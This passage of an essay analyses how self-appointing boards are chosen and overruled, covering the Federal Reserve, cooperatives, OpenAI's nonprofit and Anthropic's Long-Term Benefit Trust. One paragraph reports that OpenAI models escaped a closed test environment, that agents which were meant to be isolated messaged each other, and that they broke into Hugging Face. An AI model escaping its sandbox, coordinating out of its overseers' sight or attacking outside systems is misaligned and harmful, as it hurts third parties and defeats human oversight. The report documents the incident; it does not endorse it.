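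Dudley then asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why the New York Fed's supervisors had missed so much before the financial crisis. Beim's report, also from 2009, described staff who were reluctant to disagree with their superiors and too deferential to the banks they examined. It is an unusually frank account of insularity from inside an institution, but it rests on interviews and covers the supervisors, not the directors who choose presidents.

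Researchers have measured more directly how central bankers' backgrounds affect their decisions. In *Bankers, Bureaucrats, and Central Bank Politics* (2013), the political scientist Christopher Adolph studied careers in more than twenty countries. He found that central bankers who had worked in private finance tended to keep inflation lower than those who had come up through government, and he attributed this partly to their hopes of returning to finance. In *The Making of Hawks and Doves* (2021), Malmendier, Nagel and Yan found that members of the Fed's rate-setting committee who had lived through more inflation expected higher inflation and were more likely to dissent in favour of higher interest rates.

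These effects matter for a body that recruits people like its existing members. If everyone on a committee came of age during the same inflation, or worked at the same few banks, they will tend to err in the same direction, and none will be well placed to notice. But neither study compared self-selected committees with appointed ones, and a president who always nominated former bankers could produce just as narrow a committee.

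### Political pressure on the Federal Reserve

Elected politicians, the obvious alternative to insiders, have their own reasons to want particular decisions. A president facing an election would usually like lower interest rates, which lift employment soon and raise prices later. Thomas Drechsel, an economist at the University of Maryland, used records of presidents' personal contacts with Fed officials to estimate the effects of such pressure. Richard Nixon had about 160 of these contacts, while Bill Clinton had six. Drechsel estimates that six months of pressure at half Nixon's level eventually raises prices by roughly 8 per cent. That figure depends heavily on Nixon's contacts, so it is best read as a sign that the effect can be large.

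Donald Trump has pressed the Fed for lower rates since returning to office in 2025. That August he tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, one of its seven governors, over allegations that she committed mortgage fraud before joining the Fed. Cook denies the allegations and argues that Trump wants to control interest rates. No president had removed a Fed official since the bank's creation in 1913, according to Reuters' *Supreme Court rejects Trump's bid to fire Fed governor Lisa Cook* (2026).

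Attention soon turned to the Reserve Bank presidents, because five of them vote on interest rates alongside the seven governors. All their terms were due to end in February 2026, and a majority of governors could have refused to renew them. In November 2025 the governors were three appointees of Trump, three of Joe Biden, and the chair, Jerome Powell (Kitco (2025)). One more vacancy could have given Trump's appointees a majority.

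In early December the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, suggested requiring Reserve Bank presidents to have lived in their districts for three years. On 11 December, earlier than usual, the governors announced that they had unanimously reappointed 11 of the 12 presidents. Ma (2025), in *The Fed just 'Trump-proofed' itself with a unanimous move*, quotes economists who saw this as a defence against political interference. The new five-year terms will outlast Trump's presidency, but the protection is incomplete because the law also lets the governors remove a Reserve Bank president for cause.

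Renewing all the Reserve Bank presidents together could be seen as a closed institution protecting its own members. The presidents had resisted rate cuts more than the governors Trump appointed, so renewing them also preserved a particular view of policy. Later events made their caution look reasonable. *Atlanta Fed's Venable* (Schneider, 2026) reported that by August 2026 the bank's acting head still considered inflation too high, and that three officials had voted in July to raise rates. But war in the Middle East had since pushed up energy prices, which nobody could have counted on in December.

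The search to fill the twelfth post, in Atlanta, shows how slowly a process with two vetoes can move. Raphael Bostic had already announced that he would retire in February 2026. In March the chair of Atlanta's board, Gregory Haile, told reporters that he had not felt "any negative intrusion" in the search (Kitco (2026)). The directors interviewed finalists in April and planned to announce a choice in May, but never sent a finalist to Washington for the governors' interview. *美联储独立性再受冲击* (杨) relays a Wall Street Journal report that White House advisers, who have no formal role in the selection, were by then discussing their own candidate.

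The search for a new Atlanta Fed president stopped until Kevin Warsh, Trump's choice to succeed Powell, took over as Fed chair in late May. It then resumed, and Warsh could influence the outcome (Fortune, 2026). The search was still going on in September, when Donastorg interviewed the bank's former president for *Raphael Bostic is 'looking for the next chapter' after leading Atlanta Fed* (2026). Cai and Feng's model predicted such long vacancies when two divided camps each hold a veto. The new president will vote on interest rates in 2027.

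On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled five to four that Cook could stay in her job while her lawsuit continues. Three former Fed chairs, including Ben Bernanke, who now sits on Anthropic's trust, had urged the court to leave her in place. The same day, the court held that presidents may dismiss the heads of other independent agencies at will, overturning a 91-year-old precedent. But Chief Justice John Roberts wrote in a footnote that nothing prevents Trump from "trying again", provided Cook gets proper notice and a chance to respond (Sherman, 2026, *Supreme Court says Fed's Cook can keep her job for now*).

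In October Trump set up a committee to investigate Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook and planned a hearing for early November (PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026)). Its three members are his chief economic adviser, his choice for labour secretary and the head of another agency, whom he also appointed. Lawyers for both sides then asked a judge to put the lawsuit on hold, Raw Story's *Trump sics 'committee of inquiry' on Lisa Cook* (2026) reported. On 17 November Cook refused to take part, and her lawyer called the panel a façade for a decision already made (ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026)). The administration has set the hearing for 14 December and threatened to go ahead without her, according to Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won't Attend 'Unfair Hearing' in Surreal,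 SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026).

As of early December 2026, Cook is still a governor and no court has decided whether the allegations would justify removing her. The midterm elections may protect the Fed more than the ruling did. Democrats take control of the Senate in January and could refuse to confirm Trump's nominees, as a Wall Street Journal reporter noted in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Kevin Warsh Inherits a Fed Board He Cannot Reshape* (2026). Powell has also stayed on as a governor, so Trump cannot fill his seat.

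The Fed has so far resisted capture because no single person appoints all its members and few seats open at once. This arrangement also protects a mistaken majority from correction. The tradeoff would be harder for an AI safety body, because the politicians or investors most eager to correct it might be the ones it most needs to resist.

### How cooperative elections stop mattering

Many cooperative boards come close to choosing their own members, as closed corporations do, without anyone breaking a rule. This happens even though a cooperative belongs to the people who use it, and each of them normally has one vote.

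In a cooperative, the board usually starts to perpetuate itself through a nominating committee, which the sitting directors appoint. The committee proposes one name for each seat, often the incumbent's. Other candidates must collect signatures by a deadline that few members know about. If a director leaves mid-term, the board appoints a replacement, who then enters the next election as an incumbent. After a few uncontested elections, most members stop voting and sensible challengers no longer run against the committee's nominees.

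The United States has nearly 900 rural electric cooperatives, which serve about 42 million people. Most date from the 1930s and 1940s, when private companies would not run power lines to farms. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance, a group that favours local ownership, reported in 2016 that turnout in board elections was below 10 per cent at nearly three quarters of the cooperatives.

Suppose a cooperative has 20,000 members and 5 per cent turnout. Only 1,000 people vote, so 501 votes win a two-way race. If employees, directors and their relatives cast 300 votes for the incumbent, the incumbent needs only 201 of the other 700 votes to win, while a challenger needs 501 of them.

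The boards also look insular. Also in 2016, the Labor Neighbor Research and Training Center, a campaigning group, examined more than 300 electric cooperatives in twelve southern states. About nine in ten directors were men, and fewer than one in twenty were Black, in a region where about a fifth of the population was Black. Neither organisation is neutral, and comparing directors with residents gives weaker evidence than comparing them with members would. But anyone could check such counts, and the differences are too large to be due to chance.

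Low turnout may also mean that members are content. Electric cooperatives tend to do well in customer surveys, and members with reliable power and bills that seem fair have little reason to study the candidates. The test is whether members can take back control when something goes wrong. At Pedernales Electric Cooperative in Texas, one of the largest, a board-appointed committee had for years put forward a single candidate for each seat. Members sued in 2007 over how the board was running the cooperative. The next year it held open elections, and dozens of people ran. The members' unused vote proved valuable, as in Means's stockholder revolts, although it took a lawsuit to make it usable.

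### The Myners review of the Co-operative Group

Britain's Co-operative Group, which runs supermarkets and funeral homes, had a more elaborate system that failed at far greater cost. Its millions of members elected local area committees, which chose regional boards, which in turn chose most of the Group's directors. A director therefore owed the seat to a few dozen fellow representatives, many of whom had served together for years, and ordinary members could not vote a director out.

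The Co-operative Group took over the Britannia building society in 2009 and merged it into the Co-operative Bank. In 2013 the bank found it was £1.5 billion short of capital, and the Group lost control of it to investors, including hedge funds. The Group lost £2.5 billion that year. Its chief executive resigned in March 2014, calling the organisation ungovernable.

Paul Myners, a former government minister who had chaired Marks & Spencer, published a review of the Group's governance that May. He concluded that most directors lacked the experience to question the managers of such a large business, and that the layers of committees had given directors authority but ordinary members little say. He proposed a smaller board with an independent chair and a majority of outside directors who had run or supervised large companies. A separate council of members would monitor the board's loyalty to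 cooperative values, and members would vote directly at general meetings, with one vote each.

Opponents, including several independent cooperative societies with votes in the Group, objected that the plan would cure incompetence by taking control away from the owners. Under it, a board committee would look for new directors, and members would mainly approve its choices. The council could complain but would have no power to run anything. A board that finds its own successors and puts them to a largely passive electorate is close to the system Means described at the Pennsylvania Railroad.

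Both the objectors and Myners had a point. Members had elected the old directors indirectly, through several tiers, and those directors still approved the deals that nearly ruined the Group. Farmers still hold most of the board seats at large dairy cooperatives such as Arla, so member control and commercial competence can go together. But a dairy farmer's income depends on the cooperative's results, whereas a supermarket customer with a membership card has very little at stake.

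The Group settled on a compromise in August 2014, with nearly four fifths of the votes cast in favour. Its new board had eleven seats, three of them for directors nominated by members, and a council of 100 members would hold it to account. Candidates for the three seats had to meet standards of business experience before they could go on the ballot. The Group has since recovered, but it sold its pharmacies and farms in 2014 to reduce its debts, so it is difficult to say how much the new board contributed.

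## Did OpenAI's self-appointing board keep control of its mission?

OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive in November 2023, whereas the Co-operative Group's directors had struggled even to question their managers. Within five days, he was set to return and most of the directors who had dismissed him had lost their seats.

### A nonprofit in charge of a business

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation with no shareholders, and its directors picked new directors themselves. In September 2021, for example, OpenAI (2021) announced that Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University, had joined the board. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a March 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, quotes the nonprofit's purpose from its certificate of incorporation. The nonprofit was to fund AI technology that would "benefit the public", and would try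 to make it open source "when applicable".

Donations could not pay for the computing power OpenAI needed. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary that could sell stakes to investors and give them to employees, while the nonprofit's board still governed the whole organisation. Investors, including Microsoft, agreed to cap their profits at up to 100 times their investment, and OpenAI advised them to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation". They also had no rights to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. If OpenAI built AGI, the nonprofit would decide how to use it.

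By November 2023 the board had shrunk from nine members to six, because three had left that year and the others had not agreed on replacements. Four votes were now enough to dismiss anyone. Three of the six worked at OpenAI: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were Toner; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

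### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. They said in a public statement that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Brockman resigned the same day.

Over the weekend, investors and senior staff pressed the directors to take Altman back. Talks failed, and on Sunday night the board named an outsider, Emmett Shear, as interim chief executive. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone at OpenAI who wanted to follow them. On Monday more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, signed it too.

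Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats. D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined him. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, took the other seat. The board had formally chosen its own successors again, but the old directors had negotiated the names with Altman's side. They won some concessions, as neither Altman nor Brockman got a board seat back at that point and Altman accepted an investigation.

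The law firm WilmerHale carried out the investigation, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. According to the summary, the firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to safety concerns, and found that the old board had acted within its authority but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Altman rejoined the board that month, along with three new directors. The review's findings deserve some caution because Taylor and Summers, who oversaw it, owed their seats to the settlement that brought Altman back.

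### Capture or correction?

One defense of the reversal is that the employees rescued the mission from four directors who had made a poor decision and handled it worse. The directors gave no example of what Altman had concealed, and they told Microsoft, the largest investor, about the decision only minutes in advance. If OpenAI had collapsed, its researchers would probably have continued similar work at Microsoft, with no nonprofit overseeing them.

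The review's finding about trust helps this defence less than it seems to, because part-time directors learn about safety largely from the chief executive and cannot oversee it if they cannot rely on what he tells them. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that its members had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Taylor replied by pointing to the review.

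The people who forced the reversal also had a lot of money at stake. Employees had expected to sell some of their shares to outside investors. After the dismissal, those investors began to pull out and considered valuing the shares at zero, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*. The sale went ahead in February 2024, valuing OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

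The dismissal may well have been a mistake, but it was reversed because employees and Microsoft made it impossible for the directors to carry on, not because a court or an attorney general stepped in. The same pressure could also have defeated a well-founded decision, unless the directors had persuaded much of the staff. The defeat amounts to capture only if the new board goes on serving the winners. However, every later director knows that the last attempt to dismiss Altman failed, which may discourage another.

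OpenAI's directors had complete legal power over the company but little control over what made it valuable. The company depended on researchers whom any rival would hire and on computers that belonged to Microsoft, which also had rights to use OpenAI's models. The Novo Nordisk Foundation had a much easier time when it replaced most of its company's board within weeks in 2025, because a drug company keeps its patents and factories when people resign.

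### The amoral-drift argument

The Harvard chapter develops a general theory of this weakness. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales had used "amoral drift" to describe how companies with many small shareholders lose their social commitments. Suppose a shareholder would give up $1,000 to stop a company from polluting a river, and a bidder who plans to pollute it offers $100 more than the shares are worth. If the shareholder has one chance in 10,000 of deciding the outcome, refusing could cost $100 for an expected benefit of ten cents, so most people would sell. Directors who foresee this may pollute the river themselves to keep the share price high and deter the bidder.

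OpenAI had no crowd of small shareholders, and it had protected its board against ordinary shareholders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that it was still vulnerable to "superstakeholders", meaning employees and suppliers who hold a stake in future profits and whom the company cannot replace. A young company cannot afford to pay scarce researchers or a supplier of computing power entirely in cash, so it pays partly in shares. People on a fixed salary tend to prefer a stable employer, but shares give employees and suppliers a reason to favour fast growth and bigger risks. If the board resists, they can leave or withhold what the company needs, so they have far more leverage than ordinary shareholders.

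The theory fits the events of 2023 closely, but so do other explanations. Employees might have signed the letter out of loyalty to Altman, anger at an unexplained decision, or fear that the company would collapse. Over 90 per cent of them signed, so even comparing those with many shares to those with few would reveal little about their motives. The chapter acknowledges that its account of the crisis is speculative. Its prediction that Anthropic will drift too is hard to test because it has no date.

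Events since then have given mixed support to this theory about pressure from employees and investors. Within about a year of Altman's return, OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business, much as the theory would predict. Two state attorneys general then forced the company to leave the nonprofit with some control, but the theory gives little reason to expect outsiders to succeed in this way. The need for money is a rival explanation for the whole sequence, since even a board devoted to its mission might conclude that it could not influence AGI without raising the money to build it.

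The chapter suggests giving employees more shares if the company meets safety goals. But someone has to measure safety, and it should not be a board that has drifted. Share awards also typically pay out after three years, while some dangers may take decades to appear. Another proposal is debt that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission, which would dilute the stakes of everyone who pushed them to do so. OpenAI would need lenders willing to accept a low return for the sake of the mission, and there are probably too few.

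Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School worry about the opposite danger, that "self-appointed mission guardians" will sacrifice investors' money. According to their paper's abstract, reproduced on LexBlog, such guardians had existed only once before, at Ben & Jerry's under Unilever, where they harmed investors and achieved the opposite of their mission. One company is weak evidence, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation also outvotes its company's investors while owning only about 28 per cent of the capital. But that foundation's main purpose is to keep its company strong, which most investors also want, whereas the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit could be obliged to do something that costs investors nearly everything.

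### What changed in October 2025

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a company legally required to balance shareholders' returns with a stated public purpose, and to leave the nonprofit to run charitable projects. The attorneys general of Delaware and California both had authority over the nonprofit because it was a charity. After they intervened, OpenAI agreed in 2025 that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, would keep control of the new company. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) lists Delaware's conditions, and most of California's are the same.

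The Foundation received 26 per cent of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion, and the right to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a group of critics, warns that this could tempt the Foundation to favour speed over caution. By the end of 2025 its holdings were worth about $167 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

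A special class of shares gives the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors. The Foundation's board can also remove them. So can a two-thirds vote of all shareholders, but the other shareholders can remove no more than a third of the company's board in any twelve months. If every share has one vote and the Foundation still owns 26 per cent, about 90 per cent of the other shares would have to back a removal that it opposed. If new investors reduced its stake to 20 per cent, 83 per cent would be enough. In either case, the Foundation would still choose the replacement.

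The table sets out the main conditions, including those in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

| Condition | Weakness |
|---|---|
| On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission | OpenAI had not published its definition of "safety and security" by September 2026 |
| The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own risk limits | The contract that gives the committee its approval rights is not public |
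| Within a year, at least two Foundation directors must not sit on the company's board | All the others may sit on both |
| Most of the company's directors must be independent | The company's board decides who is independent |
| The company must report publicly each year on its progress toward the mission | The company writes the report |
| California gets 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control or of the company's mission | The state has no veto and would have to go to court |

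The agreement with California also lets the Foundation's self-perpetuating board choose to give up its special shares, and with them the power that makes it an overseer.

The Foundation kept more control than the first plan would have left it, but considerably less than it had under the 2019 structure. The mission used to take priority over profit in every decision, and now it does so only on safety and security. The profit caps are gone, and the Foundation no longer has a special right to govern AGI. The company did adopt the OpenAI Charter, which includes a promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first and to help it instead. Keeping that promise would be strong evidence of loyalty to the mission because it would be so expensive. But the promise is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, so it may not be legally binding.

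Critics have also noticed changes in how OpenAI describes its mission. Fortune (2026) reported that a tax filing for 2024 dropped the word "safely". Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, found that the filing also cut almost everything else, leaving one sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity. This is weak evidence of drift, because a tax form is not a charter and Delaware's 2025 account of the mission still included safe development.

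Overlap between the two boards is a bigger problem. When the restructuring took effect, every Foundation director also sat on the company's board except Zico Kolter, the computer scientist chairing the safety committee. OpenAI therefore lacks the managerial distance that seemed to help Danish foundations. In a vote to remove the company's directors, most Foundation directors would be voting on themselves and their colleagues. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes a critic who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

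### The directors added in 2026

OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a stock market listing in June 2026, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). In July it added two bank chief executives to both boards, David Vélez of the Latin American digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the American bank BNY. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, saw the appointments as preparation for the listing. A foundation with $167 billion in a single company can use financial expertise. But both banks are also OpenAI customers, which OpenAI profiles on its website, and the two men's skills match the company's needs more obviously than a safety overseer's.

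The Foundation made a quite different choice next, appointing Paul Christiano on 9 September. He researches AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, and led that work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He had also been one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Foundation announced that he would join the safety committee and attend the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. He kept a post at the US government's centre for AI standards, where he will not work on OpenAI matters or evaluate any models.

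In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over three years, and asked outsiders to judge companies by behaviour they could verify. His appointment suggests that the board did not want only agreeable members.

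The attorneys general deserve some of the credit, because their deadline for a second Foundation-only director was about seven weeks away. The *OpenAI Report Card*, also critical, calls the appointment the bare minimum, since nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sit on both boards. One commenter on *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, a copy of Christiano's post on another site, saw his move as part of AI companies' wider capture of AI safety. This worry is reasonable about the field as a whole, but it would apply to almost any expert who agreed to serve.

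### Has the safety committee used its power?

The best evidence so far comes from Kolter, who testified in May 2026 in a lawsuit over OpenAI's mission. He said that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, that its requests for more information had caused delays on many other occasions, and that nobody had resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026) welcomed this but pointed out that the dates and reasons remain secret. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the committee stopped anything dangerous or only asked for a little more testing.

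A more serious test came that summer, when OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that some of its models had escaped a closed testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, took part in the attack. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been exchanging messages since May. On 27 June OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". OpenAI did not realise that its models were responsible until a week after the attack.

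The committee's power to halt releases could not have prevented this, because the harm happened during testing. Its authority also covers how OpenAI develops models, but it could intervene only if someone told it about the problem, and OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone did. All its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in May that the company "ensures safety" and described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization", although the Foundation's committee is supposed to make the final decisions on safety. OpenAI has since assigned the committee to oversee the investigation into the attack.

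### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now owns a rival AI company, brought the case in which Kolter and Taylor testified. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years and accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business for their own benefit. On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of discussion, a nine-person advisory jury found that he had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), so the court never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose. Musk said he would appeal, The Free Press Journal reported.

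Time limits make drift hard to challenge in court. OpenAI argued that Musk had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust. A donor who sues at the first small change may have little evidence, but by the time the pattern is clear, the deadline may have passed.

The attorneys general are still in the strongest position to object, and their agreements give them specific promises to enforce. But California's agreement ends if both sides consent, so a future attorney general could release OpenAI from it.

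## Who chooses Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and who can overrule it?

Anthropic's seven founders, who had all worked at OpenAI, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust a much narrower job than OpenAI's nonprofit had in 2023. The Trust has five seats, no financial stake in Anthropic and no part in running it. Its main power is to choose most of the company's directors.

### From a public purpose to four board seats

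Anthropic, like OpenAI's business, is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh stockholders' returns alongside a public purpose and the interests of people the company materially affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, gives the company's public purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

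This status lets directors put the public's interests ahead of profit, but it gives the public no way to dismiss directors who don't. The trust is supposed to fill that gap. It is a purpose trust, which Delaware law allows people to set up for an aim instead of for named beneficiaries. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who worked on the design as Anthropic's outside lawyers, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trust has the same purpose as the company. Five voting trustees make the decisions, and a Delaware trust institution has a few administrative powers, mainly to ensure that Delaware law applies.

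Because the Long-Term Benefit Trust has no beneficiaries, someone else must be able to go to court if the trustees break its terms. Anthropic can, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough. This arrangement is probably harmless while the trustees follow the rules. But it lets the company sue the trustees who supervise it, and Morley and colleagues mention no public official with a role like that of the two attorneys general who supervise the OpenAI Foundation.

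The trust's power comes from a special Class T share that has almost no financial value. Under the original plan, the share would let the trustees elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. Anthropic promised in September 2023 that the trust would elect a majority within four years. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that the trust has had the right to elect four of seven directors since February 2026. One of those four seats needs an additional approval, so the trust can fill only three alone, one short of a majority.

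The company must also give the trustees advance notice of certain major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer, gives the examples of handing over a sufficiently capable AI model and transferring a majority of the shares. A Wall Street Journal report in Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes a power to block important decisions, which probably overstates the trustees' authority. Anthropic's 2023 description mentions only notice, and *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, according to the S-1, the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management.

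Trustees who wanted to stop a decision would therefore have to work through the board. They would first have to learn of the decision. They can ask the company for any information reasonably suited to the trust's purpose, but it may refuse in some cases, such as to protect customers' confidential information or avoid clearly unreasonable expense. They would then have to persuade or replace the directors they had elected, and the board would have to vote. This could work in a long dispute over safety policy, but it looks too slow to stop the company from releasing a dangerous model next week.

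### How trustees choose trustees

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search, and the trustees have since chosen their own successors by majority vote. The original design requires them to consult the directors and chief executive about appointments and consider their views. When the trust appointed the lawyer Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar in January 2026, Anthropic still described the selection as made "in consultation with Anthropic".

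According to Zinner's summary of the final prospectus, the board's nominating and governance committee receives advance notice of new trustees. One member of that committee is Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister. KSL explains that stock-exchange rules usually require independent directors for this work, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company". That exemption allows Amodei to serve. Even if she never objects to anyone, trustees who value a good relationship with her could avoid candidates she would dislike, and no outsider would know.

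Trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on renewals. Morley and colleagues present the short terms as accountability, because peers regularly reconsider each trustee. Short terms also give a majority more power over a minority. In the earlier model of a five-seat board, the majority had to wait for its opponents to leave. If a majority can decline to renew a colleague's term, three trustees could replace the other two within a year. Nothing suggests that this has happened at Anthropic, but three trustees at Tata Trusts removed an opponent this way in 2025.

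### The trust's majority on the board

On 14 April 2026 the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, as a director. His appointment gave the trust's appointees a majority of the board for the first time, more than a year before the deadline. Kingston, a business ethicist, answered "Kinda" after reviewing whether the trust really elects a majority, as promised.

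The trust's appointees held a majority for only weeks, until Jay Kreps, a software executive appointed in 2024, resigned in May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, an investor. According to loops, the seat was still empty on 7 October, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. So for about five months he could have won any vote that split the board between the two groups, even though the trust had a legal right to a majority.

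Anthropic argued in 2023 that a young company often works best with few people involved in its governance, and that checks become more important as its effects on society grow. This is a reasonable defence of the original timetable, but it doesn't explain why the trust left a seat empty for so long just after gaining its majority, in a year when Anthropic was preparing to go public.

### What changed when Anthropic went public

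Anthropic (2026) completed its stock-market listing on 20 November, at $83 a share. It now has five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes four of seven directors | No |
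| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

The general vote elects the three directors whom the trust does not choose and decides most other questions put to stockholders. The founders win this vote whenever they agree, because issuing more Class A stock does not dilute Class F. Public investors can vote but "generally will not be able to affect the outcome", according to the S-1, quoted in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The trust is the unusual part of this structure. Special voting shares are common, and 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock.

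Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, and together they own roughly a tenth of the company. They could give almost all of that away and keep control, and each has already pledged to give away 80 per cent. A majority of the founders decides how to vote the Class F shares, which means four people while there are seven founders. If only three were left, two people could direct more than half of the general vote. If no majority agrees, the Class F votes follow those of the Class A holders.

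Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, controls some of those Class A votes on behalf of charities that own Anthropic stock. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found two irrevocable agreements that give him these votes. They make little difference while the founders agree, but they could matter if the founders were deadlocked.

Class F disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Class A holders would then control the three ordinary seats, and the board would divide into three groups, one of which would be elected each year. If one ordinary seat were in each group, investors would need three annual elections to replace all three directors. This delay would give the trust time to respond to hostile investors, but would also slow investors trying to correct a mistake.

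Class T has no expiry date, so the trust would keep its four seats. Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that someone uncommitted to its mission acquires the Class T stock. According to KSL, the directors would still have to follow provisions on the public benefit purpose.

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing by a writer on AI, says that the founders run the company indefinitely and the trust takes over once enough of them have left. That could be decades away, so the trustees who gain the most power may be chosen by trustees two generations removed from today's, after the founders who know what they wanted from the trust have gone.

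### Who can overrule it?

The 2023 design gave three ways to make changes that could materially alter the trust or its powers:

- The trustees and the stockholders could agree to a change.
- The trustees and the company's directors could agree, but only until the trustees gained the power to elect most of the directors. After that, they would have been negotiating largely with people they had chosen.
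- A supermajority of stockholders could act without the trustees' consent.

Anthropic called the third option a "failsafe", because it is "rare to get something like this right on the first try". The required supermajority would increase as the trust gained power. Fortune (2026) described a paper arguing that Anthropic's structure was better than OpenAI's, partly because investors could terminate the trust. People worried about AI safety objected to this power, because investors could also use it to remove a trust that was doing its job.

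That danger was probably smaller than it seemed. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told Time in 2024 that Amazon and Google had no voting shares, so they would not count towards the supermajority. The founders and staff might also have had enough votes to block an override. If an override had required 80 per cent of the votes, for instance, anyone controlling more than 20 per cent could have stopped it.

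Since the listing, the main threat to the trust seems to come from inside the company. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them. Class E stock presumably exists to give employees this role, and Popular AI describes it as carrying votes on specified protections. Public investors cannot win an ordinary vote against the founders, and business partners with Class N stock generally have no vote.

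There is a good argument for giving this power to insiders. Trustees can make mistakes or be captured, and if nobody could correct them, the company would be stuck with their errors. Anthropic describes its founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Employees know more than most investors about what the company is doing, and they lose their Class E stock if they join a competitor.

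But the trust may be most needed when the founders are wrong. Dario Amodei is both a founder and the chief executive, and employees' ordinary shares would lose value if the trust stopped a profitable product. At OpenAI in 2023, more than nine in ten employees sided with the chief executive against the board. An employee vote could give such pressure legal force. It could also protect the trust if the staff distrusted the founders, which is the best reason to welcome Class E.

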